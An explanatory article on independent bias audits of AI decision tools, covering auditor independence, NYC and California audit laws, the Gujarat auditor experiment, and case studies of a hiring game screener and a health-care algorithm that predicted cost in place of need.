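# Independent AI bias audits: how they are designed, carried out and used to hold AI systems to account

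## What an independent bias audit is and why it is separate from development

In an independent bias audit, someone outside the team that built an AI system checks it against stated criteria to see whether it treats or affects groups of people differently. The systems audited score or sort people to inform decisions about who gets an interview, a mortgage or bail. Journalists and academics carried out many of the best-known audits. A paid auditing industry has since developed, partly because lawmakers have begun to require audits, as New York City has done since 2023 for certain hiring tools.

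Hiring is a good example of who can check such a system. Around 2020, employers could buy a service for screening job applicants from a startup called pymetrics. Typically, 50 to 100 of an employer's strongest performers in a role played twelve short computer games. Pymetrics trained a model to identify how their play differed from other people's, and applicants then played the same games. The model sorted the applicants into "highly recommended", "recommended" and "not recommended", and the employer received the details of the high scorers.

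An applicant saw the games and, later, the employer's decision. The employer knew its own staff and the people it interviewed, and it could read pymetrics' technical documents under a non-disclosure agreement, but not the code. Pymetrics had the code and a database of more than two million players, over three-quarters of whom had stated their sex and ethnicity. It knew less about what employers did next, such as filtering the recommended applicants by résumé.

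In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University examined pymetrics' source code, the records of seven completed client projects and the full data for one of them, which is more access than outsiders usually get (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). They confirmed that the code tested models against the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. They found no demographic data among the training inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by doctoring the training data, and failed. However, the software did not stop a pymetrics data scientist from uploading an untested model. To prevent that, the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a colleague's review.

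The team had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule itself or look at combined groups such as Asian women. It also did not examine whether the games predict job performance or how the tool had fared with real applicants.

### Bias, protected groups and audits

Bias can mean a systematic error that falls more heavily on one group. For example, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that a score US courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Bias can also mean unequal outcomes, regardless of errors. US employment law recognises two forms of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact is using a neutral-looking process that produces substantially different results for a protected group, meaning people who share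 such a trait.

Evidence of bias in one of these senses does not establish bias in the others. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The outcomes are unequal, and the impact ratio, 30% divided by 50%, is 0.6, well under four-fifths. Determining whether the tool made more mistakes about women would also require evidence of how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. A court would decide whether the employer broke the law, and would also consider how closely the test relates to the work.

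There is [no settled meaning of "algorithmic audit"], a problem raised in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) usefully define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, aimed at accountability. A fairness study of a model that researchers built just for that study would not count. The definition's bar for independence is fairly low. The assessors must be operationally distinct from the engineers, but they can be a separate team in the same company.

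*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sets out the usual division of audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. Amazon made headlines in 2018 for dropping a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines the system, as the firm ORCAA did for the screening company HireVue. HireVue then put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. A third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation, and ProPublica is the standard example.

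By that test the Northeastern audit was second-party, because pymetrics signed a contract for it and paid the university. The auditors preferred to call it a "cooperative audit". When pymetrics advertised a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter, citing the company's funding and its employees' co-authorship of the paper. People use the term loosely. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply "third party" to ostensibly independent bodies that someone engages to do an audit, and say that people do not conventionally call the work of journalists and academics auditing. A buyer who reads "third-party audit" on a vendor's website still has to find out who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could have stopped publication.

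### How an audit differs from evaluation and monitoring

Developers test for bias too, and they should. The guide *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) has project teams fill in a bias self-assessment during planning and revisit it at each later stage. This testing is part of development, and its aim is to find problems while the team can still fix them. Pymetrics, for example, used one set of labelled players, usually more than 10,000, both to search for a fair combination of features and to test the finished model. A model chosen from many versions because it did well on one dataset can be expected to do somewhat worse on new people. Pymetrics did retest its models on real applicants, so this effect may not have hidden anything serious, but it is a good reason for an auditor to keep data that the developer has never used.

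Routine performance monitoring tracks whether a live system still works, but overall accuracy can hide worse results for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of applicants and the tool's error rate for that group doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rises by only half a percentage point. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a rubric of 28 production tests that Breck and colleagues published in 2017. Seven of the tests concern monitoring, and none of those seven covers fairness. Some commercial products do monitor bias. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, recomputes bias measures on each scheduled batch of live data and raises an alert when they leave an allowed range. Such monitoring is useful evidence for an audit, but it is a poor substitute for one because the organisation running the system normally chooses the measures and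 reads the alerts.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Organisational decoupling means that the people who audit a system are not the people who develop it, and have different incentives. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade the degree of decoupling. The lowest level is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by an outside firm that the auditee pays. At the highest level, someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. The scale was designed for AI agents, which act with little supervision, but it fits hiring tools just as well.

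Technical decoupling means the audit runs without the developer's code. For many purposes an auditor needs only a table with one row per applicant, showing the system's inputs, its output and the applicant's group. With *Aequitas* (2018), an early open toolkit, the user uploaded a system's data, chose the groups and measures, and got back a bias report. Data scientists could use it to compare models they were still building, and policymakers could use it on a finished one. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) separates the roles further, into a data provider, a model maker and an auditor. The auditor generates artificial records that imitate the real ones, deletes the real ones, and uses the artificial ones to test every later model.

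An audit can have one kind of decoupling and lack the other. The Northeastern team worked for a different institution, yet it ran pymetrics' code on pymetrics' data inside a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up. The team had to assume in good faith that this setup matched the live product, though a live demonstration gave some support. Ghanem and Al-Bander would count that against an audit. They also grade who could have altered the evidence and whether auditor and auditee share components that might fail together, and they use the lowest grade as the overall grade. However, reading the code let the team establish directly that sex and ethnicity were not inputs, which it could not have done from a table of outcomes.

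### The case for separation, and what it costs

The plainest argument for separating audits from development is about incentives. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021) observes that thorough fairness work is expensive because it takes skilled engineers away from new features and requires more varied data. Without oversight or the threat of a lawsuit, a vendor has little reason to pay for it. Employees who find a problem may also be in a weak position. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite the Google researchers whom the company dismissed and blocked from publishing criticism of large language models, and reports that Facebook suppressed its researchers' warnings about bias.

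Blind spots are harder to fix because they can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. A company that sells policing software listens to police forces, who are its customers, and much less to the people being policed. Outsiders can raise those people's concerns, but being independent of the developer does not guarantee that they will ask the right questions. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring demographic differences. When it did measure them, after outside researchers had published an audit, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

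Separation also makes a good result more credible, since few people trust a favorable report if the company could have withheld an unfavorable one. If an audit needs only inputs, outputs and group labels, auditors can run it on different vendors' tools, or rerun it after an update, and compare the results.

Independent audits have drawbacks. Outside auditors can often see only a system's outputs, because companies guard training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. Many also start late. *Foundations for fairness in digital health apps* (2022) notes that audits happen after the fact, which is a problem when the fault lies in a choice made at the start of development. Outside auditors cannot fix the problems they find, and some risk retaliation for publishing them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in 2023 that audits place the main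 burden on those with the fewest resources and draw attention away from stronger remedies.

### The 2020 case for internal audits

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, argued that external audits tended to come after a system had already hurt people, whereas a dedicated team of employees could see the data and unfinished models and advise against a launch. They drew on aerospace, medicine and finance to build an internal audit procedure called SMACTR, named after its five stages. They illustrated it with two hypothetical products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool for screening reports of child abuse.

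1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for and which principles it must meet, and assess who could be harmed and how badly.
2. Mapping: they identify and interview the people building it, and begin a list of foreseeable failures. With the child-abuse tool, a false alarm may break up a family and a miss may cost a child's life.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents, including a record of how the training data came about. The photo booth's shows that 77.8% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
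4. Testing: they feed the system inputs designed to provoke the failures on their list, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree repairs with the engineers and write the report. The photo booth might go ahead after retraining on more varied faces. The child-abuse tool might be cancelled.

Raji, Smart and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share interests with the organisation whose systems they audit, and that internal audits can turn into reputation management. They also left open how close to equal a system's performance across groups has to be. Later events bore out the concern about shared interests. Twitter disbanded its ethics and accountability team after Elon Musk's takeover, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023. By 2022 Raji, with Xu and other co-authors, was criticising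 policymakers' "outsized focus" on internal audits. This was largely consistent with the 2020 paper, which had presented internal audits as a complement to external ones and a source of documents for them. An internal team is still better placed to stop a bad product before launch, but it will struggle to persuade anyone else that a product is fair.

### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that people outside a system can see information about it, while accountability means that someone has to answer for the system and can face consequences. Pymetrics provided transparency by publishing its bias-testing tool as open-source software, but publication alone obliged nobody to do anything. Raji, Smart and colleagues add that an algorithm cannot be accountable because it is not a moral or legal agent, so the duty must fall on an organisation.

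When an organisation buys an AI tool from another, it is not obvious which of them is responsible for its results. A job applicant is suing Workday, a large maker of personnel software, alleging that its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). A federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In filings of November 2026, the company replied that it "made none of the decisions" and that each customer switches on and configures the features (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim. An applicant can hardly know whether a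 tool scored him. An audit could help to show whether a tool's scores differ by age, but a court, a regulator or a customer must impose any consequence, and Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits lead to one.

### The lifecycle of a system

Bias can enter at any point in a system's life, and early faults carry forward into later stages. The lifecycle in *Towards algorithm auditing* (2024) has five stages and ends with deployment, while the one in *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* (2026) also includes updating and decommissioning the model. Seven stages cover the whole lifecycle, and a screening tool like pymetrics' shows what can go wrong at each.

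| Stage | What happens | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Employer and vendor define good performance in the job | Past appraisals may have favoured one group |
| Data | Strong performers play the games | Nearly all of them may be of one sex |
| Training | The vendor searches for predictive features | A feature may stand in for sex or ethnicity |
| Release | The vendor tests the model and sets a pass mark | Another pass mark may give different impact ratios |
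| Use | Applicants play, and the employer adds its own filters | Real applicants may differ from the test group |
| Change | The vendor retrains the model or adds games | Earlier test results may no longer hold |
| Retirement | The employer switches the tool off | Old bias may go unexamined if the records disappear |

The retirement of a system is easy to overlook, but records deleted at that stage can't be audited later, and the proposed classes in the Workday case go back over six years of applications.

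*A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) places the independent audit in its own layer, between training and use. A first audit makes sense at that point, but relying on it alone is risky because the system may later change. For example, the Northeastern team could vouch for pymetrics' standard product as it stood in the summer of 2020, but made no claim about later versions or models customised for particular clients. By then, pymetrics had already begun to offer a new set of games for which the auditors had no data.

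## Appointing an independent auditor

An auditor's independence depends largely on the terms of the appointment. Before testing starts, someone has to choose the auditor and agree a fee. They also have to decide what other business the auditor may do with the auditee, who will own the findings, and who may publish them. In a second-party audit, the auditee usually makes all these decisions, and each gives it a way to influence the result.

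### Who chooses the auditor

An auditee that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one without anyone lying, because honest auditors differ on matters of judgement. The rules printed with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) include a worked example with 2,571 applicants. Only one group, the 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, has an impact ratio below four-fifths, at 0.789. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and an auditor who leaves out these women will report a lowest ratio of 0.806. Leaving them out is defensible, since selecting one more of them would have raised their ratio to about 0.90. But an employer could ask several auditors how they treat small groups and hire the one whose answer suits it best.

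The law firm Perkins Coie says that the employer, the employment agency or the tool's vendor may commission the audit. In the city's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data it has collected from several employers. A vendor can therefore choose the auditor of its own product and also supply the data for the audit.

### Who pays

An auditor who depends on the auditee for next year's fee has a reason to keep the auditee happy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies had more business at stake. The size of the fee matters too, because an auditor whose fee doesn't cover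 the cost of the work has to skip some of it or lose money.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, high-polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor to take readings in three seasons and report to the regulator. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to recertify every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

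The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
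4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new terms cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Average pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported more accurately under the new terms, which shows that the terms caused the improvement.

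The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements, and back-checks are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Their companion report for the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), recommended that the regulator adopt random assignment, back-checks and fixed pay. It also gave preliminary results from a separate trial that raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

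### How far the Gujarat result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, and it probably affects them too. The Gujarat audits had certification and limits on repeat appointments, yet false reporting was still widespread, which is a reason to doubt that eligibility rules alone will keep bias auditors honest.

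The remedy is harder to apply to AI audits. A back-checker in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas a second bias auditor who recalculates an impact ratio from the first auditor's table will get the same wrong answer if the auditee left some applicants out. To catch the omission, the second auditor would have to extract the records again from the employer's system. Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 certified firms in the first year of the experiment, all measuring the same pollutants by standard methods, but AI auditors vary widely in what they do.

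The fall in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI bias audits. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to reach a regulator that could close them or cut off their electricity. Employers have less to fear from a poor audit if no authority acts on the results.

Neither New York City nor California assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for independent evaluators of advanced AI, so that they would not depend on any one developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of a Californian bill, quotes the proposal. The proposal concerns catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, but a levy on vendors of hiring tools could pay for bias audits in the same way.

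### Other business with the auditee

An auditor that also sells consulting to the company it audits may lose much more than the audit fee if its report is unwelcome. An auditor that helped to build the tool would be judging its own work, and one who hopes for a job at the company has a personal reason to be lenient. To limit such conflicts in financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also supported making companies change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed.

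New York City tightened its rules while drafting them. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the first version excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool. The final version requires an independent auditor to be capable of "objective and impartial judgment" and disqualifies an auditor who:

- is or ever was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer or agency that wants to use the tool;
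- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of them during the audit.

The first test has no time limit, but the other two apply only while the audit lasts. An auditor could therefore accept a job with the vendor the day after signing the report. The definition also doesn't expressly ban the auditor from selling the employer other services, although a large consulting contract might count as a financial interest.

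### Who owns the findings and who may publish them

An auditee that owns the findings can withhold a bad report or quote only the good parts. If ten vendors commission audits and only the six with good results publish them, the public sees no bad results, even if every auditor was honest.

Local Law 144 limits this by requiring the employer to post a summary of the most recent audit before using the tool. However, an employer that dislikes one result could commission another audit and post that summary instead. The law gives the auditor no right to publish anything.

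Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would publish their own reviews and would generally be free to criticise the developer, as long as they protected confidential information. An Illinois law requires yearly independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. According to the Assembly committee, the audit report must list the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest, the state's attorney general can obtain it, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. The same disclosure rules would suit a bias audit, although the Illinois audits check compliance with a safety law, not bias.

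### California's two laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, and SB 813 provides for state recognition of those with particular expertise.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must submit a description of their procedures, which the agency will publish with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report misconduct. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general, but the agency must first give the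 auditor written notice and a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal.

The conflict rules changed during the bill's passage. An earlier draft, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee within 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed it in the 12 months before. The enacted law forbids individual auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee only while they are taking part in the audit. It also narrows the rule on past employment, barring a firm only from assigning someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the matter under audit. The law guards against people reviewing their own recent work, but an auditor can still hope for a job offer after the audit.

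Licensed accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the law's requirements on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds a violation, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. This is reasonable for independence, because accountants already answer to a licensing board, but an accountancy licence is weak evidence that someone can measure bias.

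Under SB 813, the agency recognises "independent verification organizations", auditors with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). These organisations may charge market rates but may not accept pay that depends on the result. Each must report yearly on its methods and on any funding changes relevant to its independence. The scheme is voluntary, according to the sponsor's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). An early draft would have given developers of certified systems a defence against lawsuits over harm, and so a strong incentive to look for an auditor likely to certify them. The final law treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

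| Decision | Local Law 144 | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the audit | Anyone who meets the definition | Registered auditors only | Auditors the agency designates |
| Payment | No express rule on the audit fee | Reasonable fee allowed | Market rate allowed, but not tied to the result |
| Earlier involvement | Permanent bar on anyone who used, developed or distributed the tool | No auditing one's own work; 12-month bar on certain former staff of the auditee | No operational or management dependence on the auditee |
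| Jobs with the auditee | None during the audit | No seeking or accepting one while taking part | Agency will judge how conflicts are managed |
| Publication | Employer posts a summary | Report goes to the auditee, with no duty to publish | Yearly report covers methods and funding changes, with no duty to publish findings |

### Whether a bias audit is a "covered AI audit"

AB 1405 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" an AI system needs to comply with state law. California forbids discrimination in employment, so an audit of an employer's checks against discrimination could plausibly qualify. The definition less clearly covers a calculation of impact ratios alone, which measures a tool's results without examining the controls. The agency may issue regulations, which could settle the question.

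No California law appears to require a bias audit yet. In July 2026 the Assembly committee wrote that the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. AB 1018, which would require independent audits of systems used for consequential decisions about people, was then waiting for a Senate vote. SB 503, a bill on bias in health care, had already lost its audit clause. In September Newsom signed an audit mandate in SB 1119, but *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as covering child safety in companion chatbots. For now, AB 1405 at most regulates who may do bias audits, without requiring companies to have one.

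### Objections to registration

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called AB 1405 premature, according to a California Legislature analysis. Their main objection was that the state was imposing audits before there were comprehensive standards or enough qualified auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the field also lacked rules for auditors' professional conduct.

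Supporters replied that registration would help supply what was missing. The campaign group Oakland Privacy expected new auditors to appear once there was demand, and thought a registry would help businesses that had never bought an audit find an auditor. TechEquity Action said the field needed structure to grow. Industry groups had also asked for credentialed auditors who face consequences for misconduct, and the Assembly committee's staff concluded that the lack of a framework for credentialing auditors and holding them accountable was the main obstacle to requiring audits.

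The objection is partly right. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so where none exist, registration will show little more than that an auditor has filed its paperwork. The complaint about imposing audits is weaker, since neither law requires companies to be audited. Lawmakers also moved the registry's start from 2027 to 2029, which leaves more time to agree on standards.

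The trade group TechNet had a different objection to SB 813, fearing that a separate Californian regime would add to a patchwork of state rules and that companies would face conflicting ideas of best practice. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) already counts California as the third state with an independent verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia. The enacted SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards as far as practicable, and to accept audits done for substantially similar requirements. Lawmakers also dropped a planned state commission that would have written California's own standards. How much duplication this avoids will depend on the criteria due in 2028.

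### Competence and accreditation

New York City's definition of an independent auditor does not require any particular expertise. A practitioner article, JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144*, advises employers to look for someone who knows employment law beyond the city's rules and understands the statistics of adverse impact. An auditor who will examine source code, as the Northeastern team did at pymetrics, also needs software engineers.

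AB 1405 requires an audit team to collectively have the necessary skills. But auditors will describe their own methods and list any certificates they hold, and the law does not require the agency to examine them before registration. SB 813 is closer to accreditation because the agency will consider an applicant's technical expertise and can suspend or end its designation.

At the end of 2026 neither scheme is running, and no agreed qualification exists for bias auditors. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that government work with stakeholders to develop auditor certifications. It said auditors should disclose their methods and how they judge their own independence until standards are agreed. A buyer can reasonably demand both, along with earlier reports and the names of the people who did the work. Qualified auditors still need good terms,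 as Gujarat's did despite being certified and having the right degrees.

### Contract terms to insist on

A company that wants people to believe its audit can give up, by contract, much of the control that the law leaves it. The following terms deal with the problems above:

- **Fee.** A fixed sum, large enough for the planned work and payable on set dates whatever the findings. In 2008 New York State's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require payment upfront for much the same reason.
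- **Dismissal.** An appointment for a set number of audits, which the auditee can end early only for listed reasons such as missed deadlines. A bad result should not be one of them.
- **Other business.** Full disclosure of the auditor's income from the employer and the vendor, and no other sales to either for 12 months before and after the audit. The same period should apply to staff changing sides, as in California's 2025 draft.
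- **Evidence.** The auditor extracts the data or watches someone do it, and the report lists every request that the auditee refused.
- **Back-checks.** The auditor keeps its working papers, for which AB 1405's ten years is a sensible period. A second auditor, whom neither party chooses alone, may repeat part of the work from the original records.
- **Publication.** The auditee gets a fixed period, say 30 days, to correct facts and ask for the removal of trade secrets and personal data. The auditor may then publish the report, noting what it removed and why. It may also speak to regulators and correct a misleading summary at any time.

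An employer that relies on an audit the vendor commissioned has no contract with the auditor, so it can't set these terms. It should ask the vendor for the audit contract as well as the report, and be wary if the vendor refuses.

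## Setting the scope and defining bias

Once appointed, the auditor has to turn "Is this tool biased?" into a question that evidence can answer. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe how social scientists do this with a disputed idea such as democracy. Social scientists start with everything people mean by the word and narrow it to an explicit definition. They then design a way to measure what the definition describes before taking the measurement.

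An audit of a hiring tool might define bias as recommending a smaller share of women than of men for warehouse jobs. The measuring instrument would be the rules for counting recommendations and recording applicants' sex. Warehouse workers can dispute the definition without knowing statistics, while specialists argue separately about whether the count is right.

The right definition of bias depends on how people use the system. ORCAA, the firm that audited HireVue's tool, gives the example of a diabetes risk score. A doctor could use the score to keep a patient well, but an employer could use it as a pretext for not hiring someone. In a statement to the US Senate, ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, described a method for such cases called the Ethical Matrix. The auditor chooses one use of the system, lists the concerns of everyone with a stake in it, measures those concerns and decides which are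 most urgent.

### Choices that change the answer

The scope should name the tool, its version and its settings, including the pass mark if recruiters can move it.

The scope should also specify which decision the auditor will examine. Suppose a tool lists equal shares of men and women but puts more of the men on the first page of results, and recruiters mostly contact people on that page. An auditor who counts only listed applicants will miss the resulting difference in interviews. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives page order as an example of a risk that should affect what an auditor counts. However, interview numbers also reflect the recruiters' own judgement, so an auditor needs counts of both listed applicants and interviews to work out what the tool contributed.

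Results for one population may not hold for another. The pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs, performed poorly on Black patients. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health-care organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) say this was probably because its developers had trained it mainly on White patients. For the same reason, a hiring audit should state the place, jobs and dates it covers.

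The law usually sets the minimum list of groups, but the guide suggests also asking people who know the population, who may point to rural patients or those who don't speak English. Combinations of groups matter too. Suppose a tool assesses 100 applicants from each of four groups and recommends 60 Black men, 60 White women, 40 White men and 40 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for both men and women, and for both Black and White applicants, but Black women have an impact ratio of 0.67 compared with Black men or White women.

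The auditor must also decide which mistakes matter most. In an emergency department, missing a critical patient is much worse than giving someone a quick assessment they didn't need. In a programme with few places, however, giving a place to the wrong person denies it to someone else. Early screening in hiring can resemble either case, depending on how many people the employer can interview.

Finally, the auditor needs to decide what to compare the result with. If recruiters working alone produced an impact ratio of 0.6 for women and their new tool produces 0.75, the tool improves on the old process but still falls short of the four-fifths rule and favours men. An auditee could truthfully advertise the first comparison and leave out the others, so the auditor should settle on the comparisons before seeing any results.

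### The health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

An auditor also has to check whether the model predicts what its users want to know. The best-known example of a model that didn't comes from American health care. Many health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. This help is expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need it most. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

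Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest commercial algorithms used to select patients for extra care. They took no money from the manufacturer and had no contact with the company until they had finished their analysis. Through a large academic hospital, they obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later costs and health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

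The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Health systems treated predicted cost as a measure of need.

The algorithm looked fair when judged on costs but was clearly biased when judged on health. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

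Both results can be true because Black patients generated, on average, $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work. They also cite evidence of distrust and of doctors' prejudice. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

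To estimate the effect on selection, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The swaps relied on patients' actual health, which a model can only estimate, so retraining the model does not produce the same result. When the team trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled their share.

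The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the team and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### What other checks would have missed

The original algorithm predicted costs well for both groups and did not use race as an input, so an auditor who tested only the accuracy of its predictions, or only whether it used race, would have passed it.

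Impact ratios would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those selected, so White patients had the lower selection rate, with an impact ratio of roughly 0.63. Applying the four-fifths rule mechanically would have flagged bias against White patients. Only a comparison with need showed that the hospital was selecting too few Black patients.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each score band would have made that 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%. An auditor should therefore be sceptical when a company says human reviewers will catch the tool's mistakes, and should ask for data on what the reviewers changed.

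### Finding the right target

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues say that no automated check reveals a wrong target, because someone has to decide what the right one would be. They recommend writing down the ideal target next to the actual one. The table gives three of their medical examples, along with one from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system's height and weight requirements, and one about punctuality from *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

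| Decision | Ideal target | Actual target | How bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets extra care | Future health needs | Future costs | Black patients generate lower costs at the same level of need |
| Who sees a doctor first in an emergency | Need for immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Who will miss an appointment | Choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients find it harder to get there |
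| Who can do a prison job | Strength | Height and weight | Women are shorter and lighter on average |
| Who is a good employee | Good work | Rarely being late | Immigrants may live further from work |

The ideal target is often hard to measure. A count of chronic conditions misses people who never see a doctor, so the guide recommends using several measures. In hiring, supervisors' ratings are an obvious target, but supervisors may be biased. An auditor could compare the ratings with records of the work, such as sales or errors, although these can also be unfair if managers give some groups worse shifts.

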